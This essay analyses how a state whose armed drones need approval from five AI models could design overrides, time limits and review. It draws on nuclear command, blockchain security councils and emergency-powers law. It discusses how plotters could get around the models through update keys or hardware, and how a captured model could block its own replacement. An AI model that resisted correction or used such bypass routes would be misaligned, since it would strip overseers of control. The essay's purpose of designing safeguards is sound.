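Neither reply deals with software. Little could break the law because his crew obeyed him. In the invented state without an override, an official willing to go to prison still can't move a drone. Gross thought it naive to expect a government to follow its ordinary rules in a catastrophe. A technical lock makes that expectation less naive, but it also takes away officials' ability to break the rules, on which his proposal depends.

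Engineers could put an override back into the machinery even if the law contained none. The drones might accept an official's order without the models' approval, even though the official would commit a crime by giving it, and the system could publish the order immediately.

Gross's scheme might work for an honest official who faces a false veto during an attack, but it works much less well against a plotter. Suppose the crime carries 20 years in prison. An honest official who sees a 90% chance of ratification faces an expected sentence of two years, and so does a plotter who sees a 90% chance of a successful coup, because a successful plotter controls the prosecutors. Better automated forces would lower the plotter's expected sentence but not the honest official's. The scheme needs a public that can still punish people afterwards, so it can't safely cover orders that might disable the legislature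 or the courts.

### If the law provides no override, someone may build one

Gross suspects that even absolute bans would not restrain a government that thought the nation's survival was at stake. Ackerman makes a similar prediction about paralysed politicians. If the same is true of the five models, a rule with no official override will get an unofficial one. Whoever holds the drones can replace their software, remove the approval check, or buy drones without one.

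That is plausible, and the operators at Bayer did something like it with a borrowed login. But a bypass that takes days and dozens of people is far less useful for a coup than a code that one official can enter, because it restores some of the dependence on other people that automation removed. If a fleet has 2,000 drones and each takes a technician an hour to refit, twenty technicians would need 100 hours, and any of them could refuse or warn a journalist.

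If the drones accept software updates by radio, however, one person with the signing key (the secret code that proves an update is genuine) could remove the models from the whole fleet in minutes. Abolishing the override would therefore change very little if the key stayed in the president's office.

Advocates of an official override can answer that an unofficial one has no defined scope, time limit or record. That is a good argument when officials are honest. But a plotter will use whichever route is easier, so adding an official route helps against plotters only if it leads the state to close the others.

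Let *u* be the chance that a plotter gets around the models through the hardware or the updates, and *q* the chance of abusing an official override, as before. If the chance of corrupting all five models is negligible, the total risk without an official override is *u*. With *u* at 5% and *q* at 10%, adding the override raises the risk from 5% to 14.5%, by the same formula as for the panel and the override. Suppose the state also seals its hardware more tightly, because honest officials no longer need a secret way around the models, and *u* falls to 1%. The total risk is still 10.9%. With that fall in *u*, the override lowers the total risk only if *q* is below about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much an official override has to reduce the risk of other ways around the models before it makes a state safer from a coup.

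### A veto that nobody can lift

A rule with no override could leave the country undefended. A faulty update could make several models refuse every order, or a foreign intelligence service could corrupt them shortly before an invasion.

The problem gets worse if removing a model also requires the panel's approval, since a captured model could then block its own replacement. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if people can correct it or shut it down without resistance. A panel that nobody is allowed to change isn't corrigible, even if each model in it would accept correction.

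People can keep the power to correct the models without an override. An override lets a particular order through, while replacing a model changes which models vote on later orders. If a replacement took effect only after a week of public notice, a president who wanted parliament surrounded that night could not use it to get the order approved, but the state could still remove a model that a vendor had trained badly.

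A patient president could also abuse replacement by swapping the models one at a time until all five were compliant, so independent bodies would have to choose and test the new ones. Replacing a model with a week's notice can deal with failures that develop slowly, but it is too slow to help a country under missile attack, which would need some other answer.

### How nuclear command handles the same conflict

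Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one goal tend to harm the other. A concurrence rule involves the same conflict, and nuclear command is probably its closest precedent.

Two-person rules are mainly meant to ensure that weapons are never used without authorization. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Launching a land-based missile takes two officers turning keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. But one missile officer told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum in the 1970s that a single person could turn both with a spoon and a piece of string.

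According to public accounts of the Minuteman missile, each squadron also has five underground launch centres, and a launch normally takes commands from two of them. If only one sends a command, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the order. Silence from the other four centres eventually counts as consent because an enemy's first strike might have destroyed them, whereas the invented state's rule treats silence as a refusal.

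None of these people judge whether the war is wise. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the checks further down the chain of command mostly confirm that the order is genuine, although officers may refuse an unlawful one. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last weeks as president, later said he had told commanders to check unusual orders with him first. If so, he created an informal veto because the law provided none. The five models would judge the order itself, so a concurrence rule would be much more ambitious than anything in nuclear command.

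Coded locks keep a weapon from working without a code that its crew doesn't normally have. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops had access to some of those weapons. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. Someone with enough skill and time might still get around the lock, but the delay gives others a chance to recover the weapon.

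The military didn't always welcome the locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had set the Minuteman code to eight zeros for years so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s, because a submarine that had lost contact with headquarters might never receive a code.

Governments have also delegated authority in advance. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or anyone who could act in his place. Britain's prime minister writes sealed letters instructing submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to former officers, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis, and it could then pass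 launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders.

In these cases governments decided beforehand who could act when communications failed, rather than giving someone a general power to cancel the safeguards. They had a strong reason to decide in advance, because an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing one leader or cutting a cable would have an incentive to strike first.

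The same reasoning supports advance authority for drones that defend a country against attack. It doesn't extend to orders against the country's own institutions, because no enemy gains anything if such an order arrives a day late. Eisenhower's delegation also shows the risk of secrecy. The public learned of it only decades later, and a government could hide an override of its AI models in the same way.

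### Which orders need a way around the models

An override is worth having if it prevents more harm than it makes possible. Over some period, let *N* be the number of lawful, urgent orders of one type, *f* the share that the models block, and *B* the harm from each block. Let *q* be the chance that somebody abuses the override in that period, and *A* the harm if they do. If an override would rescue every blocked order, the state should have one when

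*N* × *f* × *B* > *q* × *A*

The answer depends on the type of order, so a single override for all of them makes little sense.

| Type of order | Harm if the models block a lawful order | Harm if someone abuses the exception | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Many deaths within minutes | Small, if the weapons can hit only missiles | Exempt in advance |
| Repelling an invasion | Loss of territory or of the state | Large, if the forces can turn inward | Authority delegated in advance, for defence only |
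| Sending unarmed drones to a flood | Deaths over several hours | Usually small | Fewer approvals, or a simple override |
| Using armed drones against gunmen in a city | Deaths, though human police can respond | Large | Human approvals to replace missing ones |
| Using force against a legislature, court or election authority | Usually small, because lawful cases are very rare | Loss of constitutional government | No override |

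For missile defence, which allows only seconds for a decision, *f* is probably close to 100%. An invader could also make *f* very high by jamming or corrupting the models. A state that relied on its peacetime error rates would badly underestimate how often the panel would fail in a war.

Suppose a lawful order to use force against the legislature arises once in 50 years, and a four-of-five rule fails to approve it in time in 0.84% of cases, the figure calculated earlier. If the override has a 10% chance of being abused over the same 50 years, it would be worthwhile only if a blocked order did about 12 times as much harm as a coup. Under unanimity, where 14% of lawful orders fail, a blocked order would have to do only about 70% as much harm as a coup. A state that has already reduced its false vetoes can therefore refuse an override for these orders with much more confidence.

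Delay in sending forces to protect a parliament can do harm. On 6 January 2021 a crowd broke into the US Capitol, and National Guard troops arrived more than three hours after the head of the Capitol Police had asked for them. If automated forces had been the only help available, and the models had wrongly refused to send them, people might have died while officials looked for a way around the refusal.

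Some of that risk is avoidable. Human police can guard a legislature, and human troops can reinforce them without any model's approval. But a plotter could use an exception for "protecting" parliament, since a force that surrounds the building to keep attackers out can also keep the members out. If a state allows no override for such orders, the models may block a genuine rescue. That seems the better risk to take, provided the state keeps enough people to attempt the rescue without the machines.

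## Limits on who can start an override and what it can authorise

The invented state gives its override to one official and puts no conditions on its use. For orders where a state does want to be able to bypass the models, such as sending armed drones against gunmen in a city, it can limit who may use the override, when, and for what. Blockchain projects offer good examples because many publish exact rules for their emergency councils.

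### Three of five holders

The state could give the power to five people and require three of them to agree. Suppose a plotter has an independent one-in-ten chance of corrupting each holder. The chance of corrupting at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single official. The same sum shows how often the override would fail when the state needs it. If each holder is unreachable one time in ten, at least three will be unreachable about 0.9% of the time. A single official would be unreachable 10% of the time, so three-of-five is better on both counts.

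| Holders who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a fourth holder makes sense if abuse would do much more harm than a failed override, which is probably true of armed forces used at home.

The number of unreachable holders depends on how long the state can wait. *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), by L2BEAT, a research group that monitors networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that the council of one such network, Arbitrum, takes at least 24 hours on average to act because its members check each proposal with their own tools. Council members at ZKsync, another of these networks, have six hours to respond. If the state's holders had only ten minutes, each might be unreachable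 30% of the time, and a rule requiring three of five holders would fail 16% of the time.

The size of the group matters as well as the percentage that must agree. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) considers a council of eight that needs six votes to act. He assumes each member has a 10% chance of "breaking", meaning either signing something wrong or failing to sign something right. The chance that at least six members break, which is enough to force a wrong result, is about 1 in 43,000. The chance that at least three break, which is enough to stop the council from acting, is 3.8%.

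In April 2026, ZKsync's voters approved a proposal by the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to shrink from 12 members to eight while still requiring 75% of them to agree on its most important decisions. Under Buterin's assumptions, shrinking the council without changing that percentage raised the chance of capture from about one in six million to one in 43,000, and the chance that the council can't act from 2.6% to 3.8%.

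### Holders who answer to the same leader

These figures assume that the holders are independent. If one leader picks all five for their loyalty, they amount to a single holder, and the chance of abuse goes back to 10%. If that leader is the plotter, the chance is close to 100%.

Controlling even some of the holders also helps a plotter a great deal. A president who already controls one of the five needs two of the other four, and has a 5.2% chance of getting them. A president who controls two needs only one of the other three, and has a 27% chance, which makes the panel easier to abuse than the single official it replaced. A four-of-five rule would reduce that chance to 2.8%.

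Buterin warns that council members could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Ethereum networks at the middle of three security levels must therefore have enough members from outside the main organisation to block a decision. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which defines those levels, counts all signers from one organisation as a single member. A blocking group prevents insiders from acting alone, but it doesn't make the risk small. In a panel of five that needs three votes, three outsiders are enough to block, and the president with two loyal holders still has that 27% chance.

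Grouping holders by institution protects better against abuse. Lido, a service that pools Ethereum deposits, has a committee for breaking deadlocks made up of three smaller committees, drawn from software builders, companies that run its computers, and the wider Ethereum community. Lido's *LIP-28* requires two of the three to agree, each by a supermajority. Suppose a state had three such groups of five, each deciding by three votes, and needed two groups to agree. If each member independently had a one-in-ten chance of supporting an abusive override, the risk of abuse would be 0.02%. A president who controlled one whole group would have only a 1.7% chance of getting a second to agree.

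ZKsync's *Schedule 2* goes further and requires all three of the network's governing bodies to approve an emergency change to its program. This protects better against capture, but it also lets any one body block a necessary repair.

L2BEAT attributes security councils' resistance to capture mainly to how they choose members. Arbitrum's token holders elect its council members for one-year terms, half at a time, while the company behind the Taiko network picked all of Taiko's council, including some of its own employees. L2BEAT also says that hackers and impostors have not yet succeeded against a security council. That is true only for the kind of network it reviews, since attackers captured Drift's council, which was also called a security council.

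An absent holder can also block an override without explaining why. L2BEAT points out that at Arbitrum everyone can see which members signed, but not whether the others were opposed or just unavailable. A state could require each holder to record a yes or a no and investigate unexplained silences afterwards.

### Keeping the declaration away from whoever gains from it

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that one body should declare an emergency and another should receive the emergency powers. In a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Hayek Explains Emergency Powers*, he proposes that the body declaring the emergency should give up its normal powers and keep only the right to take back the emergency powers it has granted. A committee of the legislature would always be available to grant the government limited powers until the full assembly could meet.

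In reply to Schmitt, Hayek accepts that a body able to give itself special powers by declaring an emergency would be the true sovereign, but he denies that a constitution has to create such a body. Roman consuls followed a similar principle when they named someone else as dictator.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, finds that 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions in 2017 let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Only 56% required anyone else to approve the declaration.

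Six South Korean parties proposed a constitutional amendment that would make the president seek parliament's approval for martial law. The speaker dropped the vote in May 2026 after the conservative opposition filibustered, according to Reuters' *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026). A new speaker called for another attempt in July, according to Ryu and Choi's *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law* (2026).

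Separation fails if the two bodies want the same thing. The Mises Institute article makes this objection to Hayek and argues that only groups with opposed interests would check each other. A leader who has filled the legislature with loyalists, as in an executive coup, could get a declaration from it whenever he liked. Guaranteeing the opposition a share of the committee's seats and requiring some opposition votes would make that harder.

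In the invented state, the president commands the automated forces and so gains the most from an override. The president should be able to request one but not declare the emergency, serve as a holder or appoint the holders.

### Evidence that the holders don't control

A condition for starting an override restrains those who hold the override power only if they can't meet it simply by declaring it met. BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025) reports that South Korea's President Yoon was deadlocked with parliament when he declared martial law, and that he offered little evidence of the "anti-state" forces he claimed to be fighting. A rule requiring outside evidence of a threat would have ruled out that declaration, at least formally.

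Deadlock alone should never be enough to start an override, because a plotter can cause it by silencing a model. An override should start only when somebody other than its holders confirms that a model isn't answering and separate evidence shows that people are in danger.

At L2BEAT's highest security level for Ethereum networks, a council may act quickly only on errors that the system itself has detected. Polygon's zkEVM network, for example, enters an emergency mode if someone submits two valid proofs that give different results for the same transactions. The two results can't both be right, so the program must be broken, regardless of what the council thinks. Buterin adds that the council should then only choose between the conflicting results, not supply its own.

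River gauges can confirm a flood and seismometers an earthquake, and agencies that the president doesn't run can publish the readings. Few other threats to a state produce evidence that good. No instrument can measure whether a protest has become an insurrection. A state could ask for reports from hospitals, local police and a city government instead, but each of them could be mistaken or under pressure.

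Suppose a plotter can fake any one source 10% of the time, and each source fails to confirm 10% of real emergencies. If the law requires two of three sources to confirm an emergency, the plotter succeeds 2.8% of the time and the sources miss 2.8% of real emergencies. Adding this requirement to the three-of-five rule for holders lowers the chance of abuse from 0.86% to 0.024%, but raises the chance that the override fails in a real emergency from 0.9% to 3.6%.

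The first of those results assumes that faking the evidence doesn't make it easier to win over the holders. But convincing false evidence could persuade honest holders too. If it always did, the chance of abuse would be at least 2.8%, the chance of faking two sources. Holders should therefore also check the danger another way, for instance by calling people at the scene.

Lido's committee for breaking deadlocks can only carry out proposals that Lido's voters have already approved, or restart parts of the system that somebody has paused. Because of these limits, it need not contradict the rule about deadlock, even though only a deadlock activates it. A president's order to deploy drones hasn't passed any vote, so a deadlock is no reason to carry it out.

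Even perfect evidence of an emergency doesn't show that an order is related to it. Any independent weather service would have confirmed the hurricane that struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president. But Bjørnskov and Voigt recount in *State of Emergency* that he used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped to establish decades of dictatorship.

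### Acts that an override can never authorise

A limit on scope restrains a leader like Trujillo by specifying what the emergency allows. The law can list permitted acts, excluded acts or both. A list of permitted acts is safer, because a plotter can search a list of exclusions for something its drafters forgot. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes an emergency committee that could pause only two named parts of the system, and only once.

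For a state, the permitted acts might include carrying rescue equipment, searching for survivors, and using armed drones against people who are shooting at others. No override should authorise force against the legislature, the courts or the people running an election, or any act that prevents them from working, even if the act is on that list.

Such exclusions are becoming more common. By 2017, 15% of constitutions with emergency provisions expressly barred anyone from dissolving the legislature during an emergency, while none adopted before 1950 did. Some also forbid constitutional amendments until the emergency ends.

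South Korea added limits to its Martial Law Act in July 2025. According to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025), soldiers and police may no longer enter the National Assembly without its speaker's approval, and the act prohibits any other attempt to obstruct lawmakers. The second rule matters more for automated forces, because drones could stop a vote by surrounding the building without entering it.

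But Yoon already had no legal power to close the Assembly in 2024, and he sent troops anyway. The new wording may help an officer recognise and refuse an unlawful order. Software that doesn't check whether an order is lawful would still carry it out, so a state with automated forces has to build the exclusions into the system that accepts orders.

The override should also be unable to change its own rules. If it could remove a holder, lower the number of votes needed or replace a model, one abuse would make later ones easier. The Scroll network's development team held no vote before dissolving the 12-member council that reviewed the team's changes for honesty. L2BEAT thinks the team should have held one and that such a change should have taken at least 30 days.

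Scroll also shows why a list has to cover every route to the same result. Its team could adjust certain fees without the council's approval. Over six days the team raised two of the fee settings, and users paid far more than they should have. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from abuse but had no means to monitor those fees. A state could make a similar mistake if it limited orders to "deploy" drones but left officials free to change patrol routes.

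### Who decides whether an order is on the list

Some limits need no judgement. For example, software can stop an armed drone from going within a kilometre of parliament, whoever gives the order. Such a limit is easy to test, but a plotter could get around it by blocking the roads two kilometres away, feeding the drones false positions, or waiting until parliament meets somewhere else.

A judge could assess an order's purpose, which a map can't do. But a judge may take hours, and in an emergency has to rely mostly on what the government says is happening.

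The models are fast enough and could assess both the purpose and the likely effects of an order. Suppose the law required them to judge a narrower question than usual, which is whether the order obstructs the legislature, a court or an election. At the error rates used earlier, letting any one of the five models exclude an order would block 9.6% of permitted orders, while requiring two objections would block 0.38%. About one forbidden order in 2,200 would get past the two-objection rule, or about one in 100 if 1% of deceptions fooled every model.

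However, a model can enforce the list only if the override leaves it running. An override that suspends all five models also removes the only fast check on whether an order is within the override's scope. Whoever used it could then station troops around parliament and call it a rescue mission, and the map would be the only remaining restriction.

The law also needs a default for orders that are not clearly permitted or excluded. Permitting them would give a plotter a reason to word orders vaguely, while excluding them would require the government to explain what it wants to do and would delay some rescues.

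### Replacing one vote instead of suspending five models

The holders could instead fill in for a model that hasn't answered, while the other models vote as usual. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* describes a similar design. Three systems, built on different principles, check a network's results, and two of them must agree. A council may change one of the three immediately but must wait 30 days to change either of the others. In an emergency, the council can therefore influence only one of the two approvals a result needs.

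Suppose the invented state keeps its unanimity rule and one model goes offline. If three of five holders may suspend the whole panel, an unlawful order has a 0.86% chance of getting through. If they may only replace the missing vote, the plotter also needs the other four models to approve. If each model independently has a one-in-ten chance of approving, the order gets through less than once in a million cases. If there is also a deception that works on all the models 1% of the time, the chance rises to about one in 12,000, which is still around 100 times lower than with suspension.

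Replacement doesn't help much when most of the panel is down. If an earthquake cuts off four of the five models, one substitute vote isn't enough. The law could allow more substitutes, but once they outnumber the models still voting, the result is close to suspending the rule. The law should allow substitutes only for models that haven't answered, never for ones that have refused.

### Waiting periods and the right to cancel

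After the holders approve an order, the system could wait before carrying it out, so that somebody else has time to cancel it. A delay would have made a difference at Drift, where one second passed between proposal and execution. Beanstalk waited a day, but nobody used the time to stop the theft, so the law also has to name people who must keep watch during the delay.

Suppose three watchers from different institutions each have a 50% chance of recognising an abuse in time, and any of them can cancel it. Together they would stop 87.5% of abuses, which would lower the risk posed by three-of-five holders to 0.11%. But if each watcher wrongly cancels 2% of lawful orders, together they would cancel 5.9%.

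A power to delay is less risky to grant than a power to cancel. Buterin suggests letting any one council member delay withdrawals from a network for a week or two, which gives the others time to fix a serious bug. In a state, one watcher might be allowed to delay an order once, by 30 minutes, while cancelling it would require two watchers.

Other projects also make it easier to stop an action than to start one. Lido requires four of six guardians to permit a deposit, but any one of them can pause deposits. According to ENS's *Security Council*, the security council at ENS, which provides names for Ethereum addresses, can cancel an approved proposal on certain grounds but can't start anything itself.

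The power to stop a system also needs a limit. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how Scroll allowed a small group to pause the network indefinitely but required a majority of the council to restart it. A minority could have kept the network frozen by refusing to sign, so Scroll gave a smaller group of council members the power to restart it.

Delay in an emergency can be expensive. During the Kelp DAO theft, according to Robby Greenfield's comment on Arbitrum's forum, the lending project Aave couldn't adjust its risk settings quickly enough while about $8 billion was exposed. But L2BEAT warns that an attacker could also create time pressure to get a harmful proposal past a council. It recommends that the network's operator immediately pause the system for a limited time and leave the council to decide more slowly what to do next.

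Some emergencies, such as missile attacks, invasions and floods, can't wait even ten minutes, so orders to respond to them need exemptions, delegated authority or fewer approvals instead of this procedure. An order to halt drones should never have to wait either.

An attack by gunmen in a city is the hardest case. More people may die with each minute of delay, but armed drones could also kill bystanders or be turned on a crowd. A wait of a few minutes is probably tolerable if human police are already on their way, but much harder to defend if the state has no police nearby.

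### Witnesses

A witness has no vote but must be present when the holders use the override, and can tell others what happened. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has witnesses at its regular ceremonies for using the master key that protects the top of the domain name system. At least three of seven outside volunteers must help to unlock the equipment at each site. Other people watch them follow a written script, and ICANN streams the event online.

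In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of the volunteers from travelling, so several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. Nothing went wrong, and public observation probably helped, but the keys were no longer held by separate people, much as at Formosa's Delaware City plant. A state should expect its own procedure to face the same pressure, since the crisis that calls for an override may also stop people from reaching the room.

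Many companies keep emergency-access ("break-glass") accounts, which let an administrator in when the normal sign-in system fails. Microsoft advises customers to have at least two and to set up an alert for every sign-in to them. An alert can partly replace a witness, but only if it goes to somebody other than the person using the account.

For automated forces, the witness should be in the room where the order enters the system, see its full text, and have a line to the legislature and the press that the president can't cut. This would deter a plotter who needs surprise. It would be less effective against one whose drones could reach parliament before anybody reacted, which is a reason to combine a witness with a waiting period.

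If the override does not work without a witness, someone can disable it by keeping the witness away. Having several witnesses on duty at once would make that harder. Choosing them by lot from a larger pool would also make it harder to bribe or threaten the right people beforehand.

### The invented state's override, redesigned

The state could replace its one vague sentence with these rules:

- **Ordinary approval.** Four of the five models must approve a deployment. An order that could obstruct the legislature, a court or an election needs all five and has no override.
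- **Declaration.** A standing committee of the legislature declares the emergency, with some opposition votes, and can withdraw the declaration at any time. The president can only ask for one.
- **Holders.** The supreme court, the legislature's majority, the opposition, the regional governments and the national auditor each choose one holder. Three must agree to each order.
- **Trigger.** An outside monitor confirms that a model has been silent for ten minutes, and two of three independent sources confirm the danger.
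- **Effect.** The holders may supply one missing approval for one order on the permitted list. They can't replace a refusal, and they can't change the models, the holders or these rules.
- **Delay and witness.** An armed deployment waits five minutes in front of a witness. Any one watcher can add 30 minutes once, and two can cancel it.

Suppose a plotter defeats the declaration, the trigger, the delay and the witness, and can silence any model at will. An order that isn't on the excluded list then gets through if four models wrongly approve it, or if three do and three holders add the last approval. If each model and each holder has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving the order, and their failures are independent, the chance that four models approve it is 0.046%. The override raises the total chance of the order getting through to only 0.053%. Under the original law, that chance was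 about 10%.

The design also works fairly well if the holders are corrupt. A president who controls three of them still needs three models to approve, which happens 0.86% of the time. Under the original law, a president who controlled the holder did not need any model to approve.

The override would still be useful. With the earlier rates of 2% false vetoes and 1% late answers, a four-of-five rule fails to approve 0.84% of lawful orders in time. Replacing one silent vote lowers that to about 0.39%, if the evidence arrives and nobody wrongly cancels the order. In a disaster that silences each model 30% of the time, only about half of lawful orders would get four approvals. The override would raise that to about 77%, even if each holder were also unreachable 30% of the time. Human police and troops would have to handle the remaining 23%, and some people might die because of the delay.

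The largest remaining risk of abuse comes from outside the override. If 1% of deceptions fool all five models, an unlawful order gets through about 1.04% of the time, and the override accounts for less than 0.01 percentage points of that. If a plotter also has a 1% chance of removing the models through a software update, the total is about 2%. Training the models more independently and dividing control of the update key would lower this total, but adding more holders would hardly change it.

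## Limits on how long an override lasts and how it is reviewed

The redesigned override approves one order at a time, but its rules don't specify when the drones must stop. Armed drones sent after gunmen could still be patrolling the city a month later, and the emergency declaration could stand for years if nobody withdrew it. The state therefore needs one time limit for the declaration and a much shorter one for each order. Constitutions have long set time limits on emergency declarations.

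### Raising the majority at each renewal

Under Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities, the executive may act alone for the first week or two. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension needs 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

He expects the rising threshold to change behaviour long before it ends an emergency. A president who will soon need opposition votes has reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators can vote for the emergency during the first panic, when it would pass anyway, and later vote to end it without looking weak. A president couldn't escape the 80% step by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another, because the threshold for a new one would start high and fall only gradually.

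Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60. Ackerman thinks a fixed limit is a mistake, because a real emergency might outlast it and officials would then break the law. An 80% vote to extend the emergency would still be possible in a real disaster.

A supermajority requirement doesn't constrain a party with enough seats to meet it. When Ackerman wrote, Hungary required a two-thirds vote to start an emergency. Viktor Orbán's coalition usually held about two-thirds of the seats after 2010, and the country spent years under emergency rule. The coalition could not have met an 80% threshold on its own.

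The law should also count votes as a share of all members, as South Africa's constitution does, so that a government can't reach the threshold by arresting its opponents. Suppose a government holds 220 of 400 seats and needs 60%. If it arrests 60 opposition members, it has about 65% of those who remain but still only 55% of all members.

### South Africa's 21 days

South Africa's apartheid governments repeatedly declared states of emergency, and the country's 1996 constitution limits new ones. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, or 201 of 400, and every later one needs 60%, or 240. The Assembly must debate each extension in public before voting, according to the text in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*.

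Under a separate clause of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996), a state of national defence lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days, and the president must tell Parliament where the defence force is operating and how many people are involved. A similar duty for automated forces would require the president to report the number and location of the drones.

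Ackerman says South Africa's constitution was the first to require a larger majority for later extensions of an emergency, but he thinks two steps are too few. When he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), enough to extend an emergency indefinitely. Under the scale he proposes, it would have lacked the votes at the 70% step, after four to six months. The party fell to 159 seats in 2024, so it would now need votes from other parties even for the first extension.

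No government appears to have used the procedure. During the riots of July 2021, in which more than 300 people died, the government sent in soldiers without declaring an emergency. Daily Maverick (2021) called the legal threshold exceptionally high and argued that even an attempted coup would justify a declaration only if nothing else could deal with it. For the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used a disaster law that let a minister extend special powers a month at a time without a vote in Parliament, and those powers lasted about two years. The strict procedure may have stayed unused partly because a looser one was available, much as Rome's Senate found a looser substitute for the dictatorship.

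### How the American limit failed

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which each new emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a vote of both chambers, which the president couldn't veto.

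In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that votes of this kind are unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law to end an emergency, and the president can veto it. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto effectively insurmountable. If all 435 members of the House vote, a president needs 146 of them to keep an emergency going, compared with 348 at Ackerman's last step.

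An emergency still expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared the oldest one still in force on 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on 3 November for another year, on the grounds that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that agreements from 1981 are still being carried out. In September President Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That emergency lets presidents call up reservists, and no president has let it lapse, according to *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026).

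About 50 emergencies were in force in mid-2025, according to Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records what became of each emergency. Presidents declared 33 between 1979 and the week of the 2001 attacks. By June 2026, presidents had revoked 22 of them, sometimes to replace them with new ones, and nine were still in force. Only one had expired, and by then a newer emergency protected the same property. Nobody seems to have renewed or ended the remaining one, declared in 1980.

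One of the nine emergencies, a second one concerning Iran that dates from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late. The Brennan Center still lists it as in force, so the lapse seems to have made no practical difference. A legal deadline works only if somebody acts on it, but a state can build drones that stop automatically when their authorisation runs out.

Seven of these nine emergencies rest on a law used mainly for sanctions against foreign governments and people, so they are less alarming than the total makes them seem. They are better evidence of how easily presidents renew emergencies than of how often presidents abuse them.

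### Courts and reform bills since 2025

Congress tried to end the emergency that President Trump declared in February 2025 and used to impose tariffs on Canada. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to end it that October (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*), and the House passed its own resolution by 219 to 211 in February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a veto was certain. Overriding a veto would have taken 287 of the 430 House votes, 68 more than the resolution received. Congress can succeed when the president agrees. In April 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later.

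In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Diamond explains that the Court decided what the law lets a president do in an emergency. Judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists, and nearly 100 emergency powers require only a declaration, which leaves a court little to check. However, a federal judge blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding that the president's reasons had no basis in fact. Diamond wants courts to demand more evidence when officials seem to be acting in bad faith.

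Several proposals would put the burden back on the president to get Congress's approval for a continued emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it by law, and would require the same approval for each yearly renewal. A president who didn't get approval couldn't declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that term. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill in August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025) has a similar 30-day limit. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that in November the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver also called for short deadlines, approval by Congress and closer review by courts. None of these proposals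 appears to have become law, and Diamond expects Trump to veto any that reaches him.

The ARTICLE ONE Act has a serious gap for a state with automated forces. If an attack "or another national emergency" makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the 30-day limit on the emergency begins only when Congress next meets. This makes sense after a bombing, but if a president used drones to keep Congress from meeting, the emergency would have no end date. A law for automated forces should instead end the override sooner when the legislature can't meet.

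### Why expiry is too slow

Martial law in Seoul lasted about six hours, far less than Ackerman's initial limit of one week, South Africa's 21 days or the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30 days. These limits are meant to stop governments from prolonging emergencies that they find convenient. Ackerman, for example, worries that a government will be too strong in the long run.

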